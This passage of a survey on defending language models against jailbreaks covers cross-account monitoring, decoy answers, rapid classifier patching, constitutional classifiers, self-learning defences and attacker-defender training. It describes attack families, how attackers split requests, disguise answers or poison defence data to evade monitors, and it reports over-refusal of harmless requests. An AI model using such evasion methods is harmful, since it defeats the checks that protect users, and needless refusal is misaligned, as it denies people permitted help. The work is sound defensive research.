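Six testers then attacked successive versions of the system for two months, knowing its full design and able to see its suspicion scores. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. Renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups and delay the review, so the researchers changed the system to examine a set of related groups. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues accept that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the parts of an attack can still hide some of the evidence.

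The testers also tried ordinary jailbreaks, and the system helped against those too. When an attempt failed, they often reused a variant of it in a new session or under a new name, which gave the monitor several related examples. The monitor flagged a larger share of harmful requests as these examples accumulated across sessions. Once a conversation had passed a few thousand words, additional length alone didn't have the same effect.

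Providers publish few details about their own monitoring. In a post on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists "offline monitoring", which runs separately from the live conversation, alongside classifiers, access controls and safety training. Anthropic gives no detection rates there and doesn't say whether it compares accounts, so outsiders can't tell how closely the monitoring resembles the experimental systems.

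### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them belong to attackers. The detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users. It then flags 95 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so the share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, it would punish more than ten honest users for each attacker. If only 10 of the million accounts belonged to attackers, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct, even though the detector would be just as accurate.

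A second check can improve this a great deal. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the flagged attackers and wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged honest users, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. That leaves about 86 attackers and 10 honest users, so roughly 90% of the confirmed accounts belong to attackers. Reviewing all 1,095 accounts at ten minutes each would take one person about 180 hours. In practice, the two checks may not be independent, because a security researcher's requests can look as suspicious to a person as to a program.

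The 1.47% false positive rate in the test across accounts means refusals in about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be 100,000 in a million. Even at the 2019 image study's rate of 0.1% per image, an honest user who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures could expect about one false alarm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

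### Giving the search less to learn from

A provider that suspects a search can close the account. This is the most disruptive response for an honest user, and an attacker can infer from it that something in their recent requests gave them away. Chen and colleagues suggested a random delay before a ban to make it harder to work out what triggered it, but the attacker can keep sending requests during the delay.

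Slowing the replies is gentler because an honest user under suspicion would still get an answer. At one reply a minute, a search with 800 queries takes more than 13 hours, though an attacker with ten accounts could finish in 80 minutes.

The provider can also make all refusals look the same, whichever safeguard caused them. A refusal that names the offending phrase, or comes back faster when a particular filter blocks the request, gives the attacker a hint about what to change. A uniform refusal shows only that the attempt failed, which generally makes the search longer. But honest users lose the explanation that would help them rephrase a harmless question.

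Even a plain refusal helps an attacker's search program, because it marks the attempt as a failure and the program tries something else. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the program a false success instead. The paper's system, ProAct, acts only after the model has refused a request. A second model then writes an answer that looks like the forbidden information but contains nothing useful. It works from a short summary of the request, which lowers the risk of producing something harmful by accident. A third model judges whether the answer looks convincing, and the second revises it if it doesn't. The attacker's program counts the fake answer as a success and stops searching.

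Zhao and colleagues tested this on six models with four attack programs and four sets of forbidden requests. The average attack success rate per request fell by 11 to 61 percentage points, depending on the model. The smallest drop was on GPT-5 mini, which was already hard to attack. The strongest attack program's success rate fell from 100% to 9% against gpt-oss-20b on one set of requests, but only from 95% to 74% against Llama 3 8B on another.

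False answers also worked well with a filter. An ordinary filter has to stop every attempt in a search, but a false answer may end the search after one detection. With a filter on GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the same attack program succeeded on 8% to 26% of requests, depending on the set. Adding ProAct reduced this to between 0% and 2%.

The experiments favoured the defence in two ways. The attack programs ran with their original settings, so none of them accounted for false answers. Both sides also used the same judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which decided whether attacks had succeeded and, by default, rated how convincing the defence's false answers were. An attacker who knew about ProAct could use a different judge, continue after the first apparent success or check whether the answer was correct. Many of the false answers were in codes such as Morse, and anyone who decoded them would find nothing useful.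 Checking takes time and sometimes expertise, so false answers may still hinder attackers who can't tell good information from bad.

### Costs to honest users and researchers

ProAct did not affect performance on a standard test of following instructions. But the defence acts only after a refusal, and models rarely refuse the ordinary tasks in such a test. The users most at risk are those whose harmless requests the model wrongly refuses. A nurse who asks about a dangerous combination of medicines can look elsewhere if the model refuses, but might trust a false answer.

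Safety researchers who test a model for jailbreaks go through the same long series of failed attempts as real attackers, so monitoring may get their accounts closed. False answers from the model can also lead them to report weaknesses that don't exist. Anthropic invites outside researchers to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the reporting platform HackerOne. If the model faked successful jailbreaks, the company would have to separate real reports from false ones.

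Anthropic already makes this kind of trade-off with its classifiers, which it set to block many harmless security requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic also expects to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Verified access could also spare researchers from false alarms, although it would favour those with an established employer or reputation.

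### The privacy objection

Stateful detection requires the provider to keep a record of what people send. Users discuss their health, legal troubles and employers' secrets with chatbots. A system that compares accounts may connect conversations that a user deliberately kept apart. The record could also leak, or the provider could later use it for something else.

Defenders of monitoring reply that the provider can store less than full conversations and keep the data only briefly. Blacklight stores hashes that nobody can practically turn back into the original images, and Li and colleagues suggest clearing them every day or two. The 2019 detector stores encodings instead of pictures, partly because keeping users' images longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. The buffer of 30 suspicious prompts leaves out most of what a frequent user writes.

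This reply is more convincing for images than for language. An image detector can count matching hashes without anyone seeing the picture, but a reviewer can't judge whether several text requests form one harmful plan without reading them. The system that compares accounts therefore keeps suspicious conversations in readable form. Deleting them quickly better protects users' privacy but helps an attacker who waits between requests.

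## Patching from a few observed attacks

A monitor that catches a new jailbreak gives the provider an example of it, but blocking that exact text achieves little. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to get from one example to a broader fix:

1. The provider finds one or a few successful attacks of a new kind.
2. A language model writes many variants of each, a step that Peng and colleagues call proliferation.
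3. The provider updates a safeguard with the variants and a set of harmless requests.
4. The provider tests the updated safeguard on new attacks, some of the same kind and some altered.

In the second step, the model summarises the strategy in the example, then applies it to a different forbidden request. If a pupil got algebra answers from the homework assistant by writing the request as a play, proliferation would produce plays that ask for the history and chemistry answers. The school could then train a filter on hundreds of these plays, but it would still have to test whether the filter also stops requests written as radio scripts.

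### A benchmark for quick fixes

Peng and colleagues built a test called RapidResponseBench. It assumes that the provider can recognise a harmful answer afterwards but not while the model is writing it, for example because a thorough review takes too long. The test covers three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, reads each request before the model does. The attacks belong to six families:

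- an attacking model rewords the request until it works;
- the request is part of another task, such as completing a table;
- the user asks for a warning label on harmful answers instead of a refusal;
- the prompt contains many invented examples of a model complying;
- the conversation moves towards the forbidden subject over several messages;
- the request is in code.

Each family also has an altered version, which might use a different code or put the request in a different task. For each family, one set of 100 forbidden requests supplied the observed examples, a second tested the same kind of attack, and a third tested the altered kind. No request appeared in more than one set. The experimenters varied how many examples of each family the defence received and asked a language model for 1,000 variants per family. They measured false positives on WildChat, a public collection of real requests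 to ChatGPT.

They compared five ways of updating the defence:

- **Pattern rules.** A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks, and revises any pattern that also matches a harmless request.
- **A fine-tuned classifier.** Llama Guard 2 receives further training on the attacks and an equal number of harmless requests. The experimenters then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was.
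- **A classifier on embeddings.** Another model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless requests.
- **Retrieved examples.** For each new request, the system finds the five most similar known attacks and gives them to Llama Guard 2 for comparison. This changes no weights.
- **A defensive prompt.** A language model writes a reminder to add to the user's request, and revises it until the protected model refuses the attack but still answers a harmless request.

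### How well the fixes worked

The fine-tuned classifier did best. With one example from each attack family, it cut the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the observed kinds and more than 15 on the altered ones.

Suppose that 480 out of 1,000 attacks of either kind worked before the update. If the update cut the success rate exactly 240-fold for the original kind and 15-fold for the altered kind, 2 of the original attacks and 32 of the altered ones would still work. If attempts were independent, an attacker would then need 500 attempts on average for one success with the original kind, but only about 31 with the altered kind. Both would still be much harder than before the update, when either took about two attempts.

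Pattern rules also reduced the success of the observed kinds of attack more than 15-fold after one example. Both pattern rules and the classifier on embeddings did much worse on altered attacks, as expected for pattern rules, which check the form of a text. Retrieved examples lost less of their effect on altered attacks, and the defensive prompt sometimes worked better on them than on the originals.

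All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, and the fine-tuned classifier added the fewest refusals. The test probably made the classifier look slightly better than it is, because the harmless requests for training and testing both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection. A provider whose users ask other kinds of questions could see more false positives.

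### What the variants contribute

Without proliferation, the fine-tuned classifier let through 12% of attacks, averaged over the original and altered kinds. With the full set of variants, it let through about 1.3%. Both training sets were the same size, because the experimenters repeated the observed examples in the first one, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number.

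Other methods gained less from variants. Adding them roughly halved attacks' success rate against pattern rules and the embedding-based classifier, but hardly improved the defensive prompt. Before any variants were available, though, the defensive prompt did better than either pattern rules or the fine-tuned classifier, so a provider might use a defensive prompt as a stopgap while it generates training data.

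The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. The models tested ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest instead of the weakest cut the remaining success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady across the models in between. The other defences barely benefited.

Many of the generated variants failed. In one case, the model was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but wrote one for a household device that warns the neighbours of an emergency. A classifier trained to treat that text as an attack may learn to block harmless questions. The provider can filter out such failures by giving each variant to a model without safeguards and keeping only those that produce a harmful answer, though this takes extra computation.

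### What the method takes for granted

The method can't start until somebody detects an attack, so a fast update doesn't help much against a jailbreak that went unnoticed for a month. Peng and colleagues suggest monitoring for jailbreaks and rewarding people who report them. They expect this to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use much the same strategies as malicious users. Defenders may never see an example of a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private and rarely uses.

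Even a quick update comes too late if a single answer can cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, or to cases where attackers try a jailbreak on minor requests before making dangerous ones.

The method also assumes that the attacker's next variant will resemble the generated ones. The benchmark tests this only in part, because the experimenters chose the altered attacks themselves and nobody searched for gaps in the updated classifier. The 15-fold reduction was therefore measured only against static attacks. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it. Training KataGo on known attacks likewise protected it only until the adversary adapted.

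False positives can build up over repeated updates. If each update blocked another 0.02% of harmless requests, 50 updates would block 1%, or 10,000 a day on a service that receives a million harmless requests daily. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce the number of harmless requests blocked but let some attacks through again.

### Checking the examples before training on them

The examples used to update the classifier come from attackers, so an attacker can poison them. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that this can make the updated classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. They also tried two defences.

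The first was a language model that inspected each incoming example before proliferation. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 3.8% of 300 clean ones. The miss rate varied by type of poisoned example, reaching 24.1% for the hardest type.

A false alarm does less harm here than one that closes an honest user's account, because a provider that discards a clean jailbreak example can usually wait for another of the same kind. This is a reason to make the check strict. Missing a poisoned example is more serious, because proliferation turns it into several training examples.

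Discarding a suspicious example also seems safer than repairing it. When the screening model tried to remove the harmful part of the examples it had correctly flagged, 35% ended up empty and 56% still contained traces of the manipulation.

The second defence replaced the model that writes the variants with the injection-resistant Meta-SecAlign. In a test on legal questions, the poisoned classifier had wrongly blocked 98% of harmless requests, and the replacement reduced this to zero. But the attacks in this test were handwritten and did not adapt to the defence. Meta-SecAlign had already failed against an adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues expect that automated attacks could also defeat it here. They add that a model specialised in paraphrasing might be harder to manipulate but would probably write worse variants.

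A provider can also check the new classifier instead of the examples, by comparing how often it and the old one block harmless requests on each subject. An overall average could hide a serious fault. If legal questions make up 1% of harmless traffic and the new classifier blocks all of them, the overall false positive rate rises by at most one percentage point.

### What providers have said about their own use

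Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company uses proliferation, or training classifiers on variants of observed attacks, to protect models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

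People wrote these attacks, so the test is more realistic than a benchmark of six known families. But they wrote them all before the new classifier existed, so they couldn't look for its weaknesses. The two halves also came from the same programme, and some participants may have used the same methods in both.

Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another one to two hours. Deploying it could take days. Anthropic says such adjustments can often be done within one to ten days of a jailbreak's discovery, while attacks that reveal a more basic weakness may need weeks or months of work on new defences.

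The update also raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had started to block biology in general, and that adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably correct this.

Anthropic looks for examples of attacks by running slower, more powerful classifiers over past traffic, paying $1,500 to $26,000 for reported universal jailbreaks, and hiring companies to search public forums and black markets. In May 2025, it forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The company argues that these lapses are tolerable because a would-be weapon maker would need the model's help for weeks or months, though it admits some uncertainty.

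OpenAI uses a similar cycle, which it calls a "rapid response loop", against prompt injection in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. According to ITPro, the company used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on its own successes and failures. When this model finds an injection that works, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. The company released a retrained agent and strengthened other safeguards after its automated testing discovered a new class of attack.

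This cycle can start before any outsider has used the attack, so it depends less on detecting attacks. It helps only if OpenAI's attacker finds the same weaknesses that real attackers find. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### Retraining classifiers built from written rules

Proliferation starts from an observed attack. A provider can also start from a written description, called a constitution, of what the model may and may not discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic uses. The constitution lists harmless categories, such as explaining the properties of household chemicals, and harmful ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals.

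A language model that has not been trained to refuse writes requests and answers for every category. Other programs translate and paraphrase them or add known jailbreak techniques. Another model generates new attacks from descriptions of such techniques. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on all this material and a large collection of harmless text. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

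With this design, the provider responds to a new dangerous subject by changing the constitution and generating new data. It responds to a new attack technique by adding it to the programs that disguise the requests, which it can do for every category at once. In the experiments, classifiers trained with more kinds of disguise generally performed better.

Attackers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on an early version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless categories, widened the range of disguises and adjusted the thresholds. A later version, with a constitution about chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It also blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data,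 compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

New data did not solve every problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the pair of classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden request across harmless-looking parts of a longer text and has the model put it back together. In the other, the model disguises its answer, for example by using innocent names for dangerous substances, so the answer may make sense only to someone who has read the request.

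Disguised answers are a practical case of the unknown codes that Glukhov and colleagues analysed. Anthropic responded with a new exchange classifier that checks the answer together with the request. The existing request classifier could do this job without any special training.

Reading more text takes more computation, so later versions check in two stages. In the final version, a very cheap test called a linear probe looks for signs of harm in the protected model's internal states. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

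z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The two detectors tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

The table compares four versions, all designed to block help with the kinds of weapons listed above. A serious jailbreak here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The computation column shows how much computation each version's classifiers use relative to the first version's.

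| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Computation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last version the most robust, but one serious jailbreak is too few to show that. At the previous version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 on average, so finding only one is unsurprising. There is better evidence for the new design as a whole, since the three later versions together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the first version's rate. This comparison is still rough because the versions protected different models and the testers'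 questions and rewards changed.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the last version in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the reward programme found some for the previous, two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The attacks that prompted the redesign also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues are worried by the large difference between those two attack scores, because they think attackers can probably find versions that do less damage to the answers.

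Changing what a classifier reads takes longer than retraining it. Under its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic may give a jailbreak a higher rating if it exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch.

Providers can use the same retraining process to undo excessive blocking. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its classifier blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The company then checked that the new version still generally blocked dangerous requests. In its tests, the retrained classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic says the rewriting took several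 weeks, whereas training a classifier in the 2025 test took less than an hour.

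## Defences that keep learning

In the updates described so far, people decide when to retrain a safeguard and check the result before releasing it. Researchers are also building defences that learn with less supervision. Some change while the model is in use. Others learn before release. The developer trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, then deploys the defender with fixed weights.

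*What Victims Take Away* (2026) analysed a game in which people set up models to resist prompt injections and attacked one another's models. When an owner changed a breached defence, the success rate per attempt for the same family of attacks fell from 52% to 22%. When the owner left the defence alone, later attacks from that family succeeded 55% of the time. Against other players, the same families succeeded about 25% of the time throughout, so the changes seem to have brought weak defences up to the average. After 73% of breaches, the owner took no recorded action for a week, whereas a program could react at once.

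### One attack on a defence with a memory

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores its lessons as text and never changes the model's weights. Suppose a pupil asks the homework assistant for a play in which a teacher reads out the answers.

1. The system compares the request with its stored policies. It adds up to three similar ones to the model's instructions, along with the broader rules that cover them. At first it has none to add.
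2. The model writes the play, and the pupil gets the answers.
3. A judge, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the whole exchange, labels it harmful and notes what went wrong.
4. The system saves the exchange and turns the judge's notes into a policy that describes what to look for and how to respond.
5. It files the policy in a tree. It may merge the policy with a similar one, or group several under a general rule, such as a rule about answers hidden in stories.

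If a classmate then asks for a radio script, the general rule may block the request, but the first pupil still has the answers. The system stores nothing from exchanges that the judge labels harmless, so it learns nothing from successful attacks that the judge misses.

General policies worked better than a record of past attacks. Le and colleagues tested the system on DeepSeek V4 Flash with AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that builds its own collection of jailbreak strategies. Without a defence, the program succeeded on 98% of forbidden requests. Its success rate fell to 42% when the defence recalled earlier successful attacks, to 28% when it wrote policies from them, and to 18% when it organised those policies in a tree.

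### Three other ways to learn in deployment

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that also stores written rules after successful attacks. Each rule describes the disguise, such as a story within a story, but not the forbidden subject. A rule learned from a request about hacking can therefore stop a request about weapons that uses the same disguise.

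A classifier first decides which known disguise a request uses, if any, and the system applies at most two rules. A judge then rates the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more leads to a new rule. But if the classifier labelled the request harmless, the system adds no rule, even when the judge's score shows that the attack worked.

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence that learns from refusals instead of successful attacks. A small model rewrites every request before the main model receives it. When the main model refuses, the system assumes that the request was harmful and trains the small model to make such refusals more likely. It updates the small model's weights after every five inputs. This is meant to interrupt an attacker's search for a prompt that works, since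 the next attempt is often a slight rewording of the one that failed.

A search sends many similar requests, which could push the weights too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update g into a part that points the same way as recent updates and a part that is new, and shrink the repeated part to 1%:

g′ = 0.01 × g_repeated + g_new

In tests on Llama 3, leaving out this step raised the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, more than leaving out any other component. The system also retrains on some of its original training examples, because a network that trains on new material tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Leaving out this retraining raised the success rate by only 1.1 points, though a longer deployment would give the model more time to forget.

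*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a guard model that replaces a suspicious request with a summary, a list of risks and advice on how to respond. Another model scores the main model's answer for safety. If the score is too low, the guard tries again, using its recent failures as context. The system also saves these attempts, which its designers use to retrain the guard.

The published tests of EvoDefense mostly measure how well the guard had learned before testing began, and give little evidence about learning from one user to the next. Li and colleagues froze the guard during the tests and did not let it use the saved attempts. In their main comparison, the guard also had only one try per request, so it could not learn from a failure within the request.

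The table gives one result for each defence. Attack success is the share of forbidden requests on which the attack worked.

| Defence | What changes | When it changes | Attack success without and with the defence | Cost to harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Written policies | After an attack that the judge detects | 98% and 18% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | Refusals of harmless agent tasks rose from 0% to 5.1% |
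| Hu and Hooi | Written rules | After an attack that the judge detects | 57% and 1.4% (Qwen2.5 7B) | Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3.6% to 9.6% |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Weights of the rewriting model | After refusals, every five inputs | 67% and 23% (GPT-4o mini) | Answers came slightly closer to reference answers; refusals not counted |
| Li and colleagues | Instructions for the current request | After a low safety score | 31% and 6% (Qwen 7B) | A judge preferred the model's answers to an older model's 78.0% of the time, down from 79.8% |

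These rates are not comparable because the models and attacks differ. Online learning accounts for only part of the fall on GPT-4o mini. The rewriting model cut the success rate from 67% to 40% with its weights fixed, and learning during the test brought it down to 23%.

### Whether the attackers adapted to the learning

A defence that learns is hard to test because an attacker can respond to its current state or to the way it learns. The first kind of attacker rewords a request after each refusal. The second also considers what the defence will learn from each attempt.

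Hu and Hooi's attackers did neither. In each test, they sent a stream of requests in one of four published disguises. After the first 20 requests, the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash fell almost to zero. Later requests used the disguise that the system had just learned, which is the easiest case for a defence of this kind. Hu and Hooi say their system also withstands an attack that combines disguises to avoid the rules, but they give no figures for it.

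EvoDefense tested its finished guard against an adaptive attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, which revised its attacks up to 20 times in response to the defended model. However, the guard's training data included attacks by the same program, so the test gives little evidence of how the guard would handle an unfamiliar attacker. This limitation also applies to the results on models the guard had not trained with.

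Le et al. and Kaneko et al. ran attack programs against defences that kept changing during the test. Kaneko et al. also tested the defence against each program without training it on that program's attacks. In one run, the attack program AutoDAN-Turbo got harmful answers to 98 of 100 forbidden requests from the undefended DeepSeek model, after a median of 3 rounds. With Self-Evolving Defense in place, it got 10, after a median of 11.5 rounds. Two fixed defences hardly helped, and the program still succeeded on 98% and 93% of the full set of requests against them.

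In another test, on GLM-5.2, Le and colleagues froze the memory after the first 100 forbidden requests and let the attacks continue. The attacker succeeded on 23.4% of all requests without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% with a memory that kept learning. A provider that stops the automatic updates therefore keeps most of the improvement, at least while the attacker uses the same program.

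None of these programs tried to exploit the learning. An attacker who knew that every detected success produces a new policy could save a working variant for the most important request. Attackers could also look for successes that the judge misses, or try to teach the defence something false. The *Rapid Poison* experiments showed that the last approach can do serious damage when a provider trains a classifier on attackers' examples.

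The contents of an agent's memory can greatly change its behaviour. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) reports an experiment that planted records of earlier attacks in agents' memories. Attacks succeeded in 40% of tests with no record, in 6% when the memory recorded that the attack had failed before, and in 81% when it recorded a success. With both records present, the rate was 41% or 44%, depending on their order.

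Self-Evolving Defense is less exposed to this because it stores successful attacks with a diagnosis of the harm, and even simply recalling them reduced the attack success rate. But Le and colleagues cite other work in which planted memories compromised self-improving agents across several sessions. Tests of a learning defence should therefore include an attacker who tries to influence what the defence stores.

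### Learning from wrong labels

Real traffic is unlabelled, so a learning defence has to identify attacks itself. In one experiment, Self-Evolving Defense generated 14 policies from 11 harmful exchanges. The agent's score on harmless tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7% with these policies fixed, and to 63.1% when the system kept learning during those tasks.

Some of those tasks had a legitimate aim but included steps that looked harmful by themselves, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled these tasks harmful, and the new policies then blocked similar harmless tasks.

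Hu and Hooi write in their abstract that refusals of harmless requests do not increase as the memory grows, but these refusals rose from 3.6% to 9.6% in their own test. They blame the classifier, which mistook innocent phrases such as "kill a process" (a computing term) for attacks. This is only part of the explanation, because the same mistakes would trigger no rules if the memory were empty, so the refusals also depend on what the system has stored.

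Learning from refusals carries a different risk. If the main model wrongly refused a nurse's question about a dangerous dose, Kaneko and colleagues' system would treat the question as harmful and train the rewriting model to produce more refusals like it. In their tests, the model predicted reference answers to harmless questions slightly better with the defence than without it, but that measure would not necessarily reveal a rise in refusals on one sensitive subject.

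When attacks are rare, even a good judge can produce more wrong lessons than right ones, just as an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. People can review written policies more easily than changes to weights, so a provider could have them approve each new policy before it takes effect. The defence would then learn more slowly, but the frozen-memory test suggests it would keep much of its value.

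### Training the attacker and the defender together

A developer can generate attacks itself instead of learning from live traffic. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request to deceive the defender, which then answers the rewritten version. A judge model scores the result, and training strengthens whatever helped each side.

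The objective is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[r(x, y)]

Here x is the attacker's prompt, y is the defender's answer, and r is the judge's score for the pair, from −1 to 1. E is the average over the prompts and answers the two sides produce. The defender tries to maximise this average, and the attacker tries to minimise it.

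In practice the score has two parts. The defender gains if its answer is harmless and loses if it is harmful. It also gains if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and loses if it does the opposite. If each part is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Defender's answer | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
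| Harmless | Helpful, harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Half of the plain requests are harmless. The attacker makes these look suspicious and is rewarded when the defender refuses them. It is also rewarded for preserving the original intent, which keeps it from turning every request into a harmful one. Without harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with another method, LLM-LAT, came close to doing this. The training almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of harmless test prompts the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

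They also prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero. The defender can therefore guarantee itself a score of zero by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score cannot be negative. If some prompt produced an answer with a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the game would not be at an equilibrium.

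The theorem guarantees safety only as measured by the judge, and only at equilibrium, which training a large model may not reach. The guarantee relies on the model being able to refuse, so it does not show that the model will also be useful.

### Results against new attackers

The tests on Qwen2.5 14B, an open model that already had safety training, suggest that training a model against an attacker that keeps learning protects it better than training it on a fixed set of attacks. On one collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate per request was 74% before the new training, compared with 51% for the model trained on fixed attacks and 37% for the model trained jointly with the attacker. Both models were also trained on ordinary conversation. The jointly trained model answered 96.9% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99.2% before the new training.

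The defender quickly learned to handle the fixed attacks almost perfectly but did less well on attacks from elsewhere, so its training results were misleading. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% when both sides kept learning.

Liu and colleagues then tested the finished models with three attack programs that adjusted their prompts to the defender. PAIR, which repeatedly refines one prompt, succeeded on 11% of requests to the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 22%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several messages, fell proportionally much less, from 76% to 66%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell only from 88% to 80%. Self-RedTeam's training game consists of one prompt and one answer, which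 may explain why it offered less protection against long conversations.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and the defender in *MAGIC*. They argue that training one model for opposite goals pulls its weights in conflicting directions. They first train the attacker on examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. Training then alternates between the two models, with one model's weights fixed while the other learns.

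MAGIC models the game as sequential because the defender sees the prompt before answering. At equilibrium, the defender must give a best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Wen and colleagues prove that no answer the defender might then give would have a negative score, whereas Self-RedTeam's theorem covers only the average score for each prompt. Both results depend on reaching the equilibrium, which Wen and colleagues accept is generally impractical to compute exactly for large models.

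MAGIC's rewards resemble Self-RedTeam's, except that MAGIC rewards only the attacker, rather than both sides, for keeping its private reasoning separate from the text the other side reads. Requiring this of the defender made it less capable in general. Wen and colleagues report better protection than the methods they compared, without a loss of helpfulness. By default, however, the same safety model supplied the rewards in training and judged the later tests. An independent judge matters because a defender can learn the safety model's mistakes as well as its sound judgments. Wen and colleagues did compare that model's verdicts with GPT-4o's, and Liu and colleagues used separate judges for their three adaptive attack programs.

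Joint training may need even more care for agents, which can do harm through tools as well as text. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender for such agents, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model. In one comparison, the attacker stops learning while the defender continues, which separates the benefit of a changing opponent from that of extra training.

### How training can go in circles

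Attackers and defenders can keep beating each other's latest version without either becoming stronger overall. Suppose the school can train its homework assistant to resist requests disguised as plays, poems or puzzles, but training against one disguise makes it lose its resistance to the others. The table gives invented attack success rates per attempt for each combination of training and disguise.

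| Attack | Trained against plays | Trained against poems | Trained against puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 0% | 45% | 90% |
| Poem | 90% | 0% | 45% |
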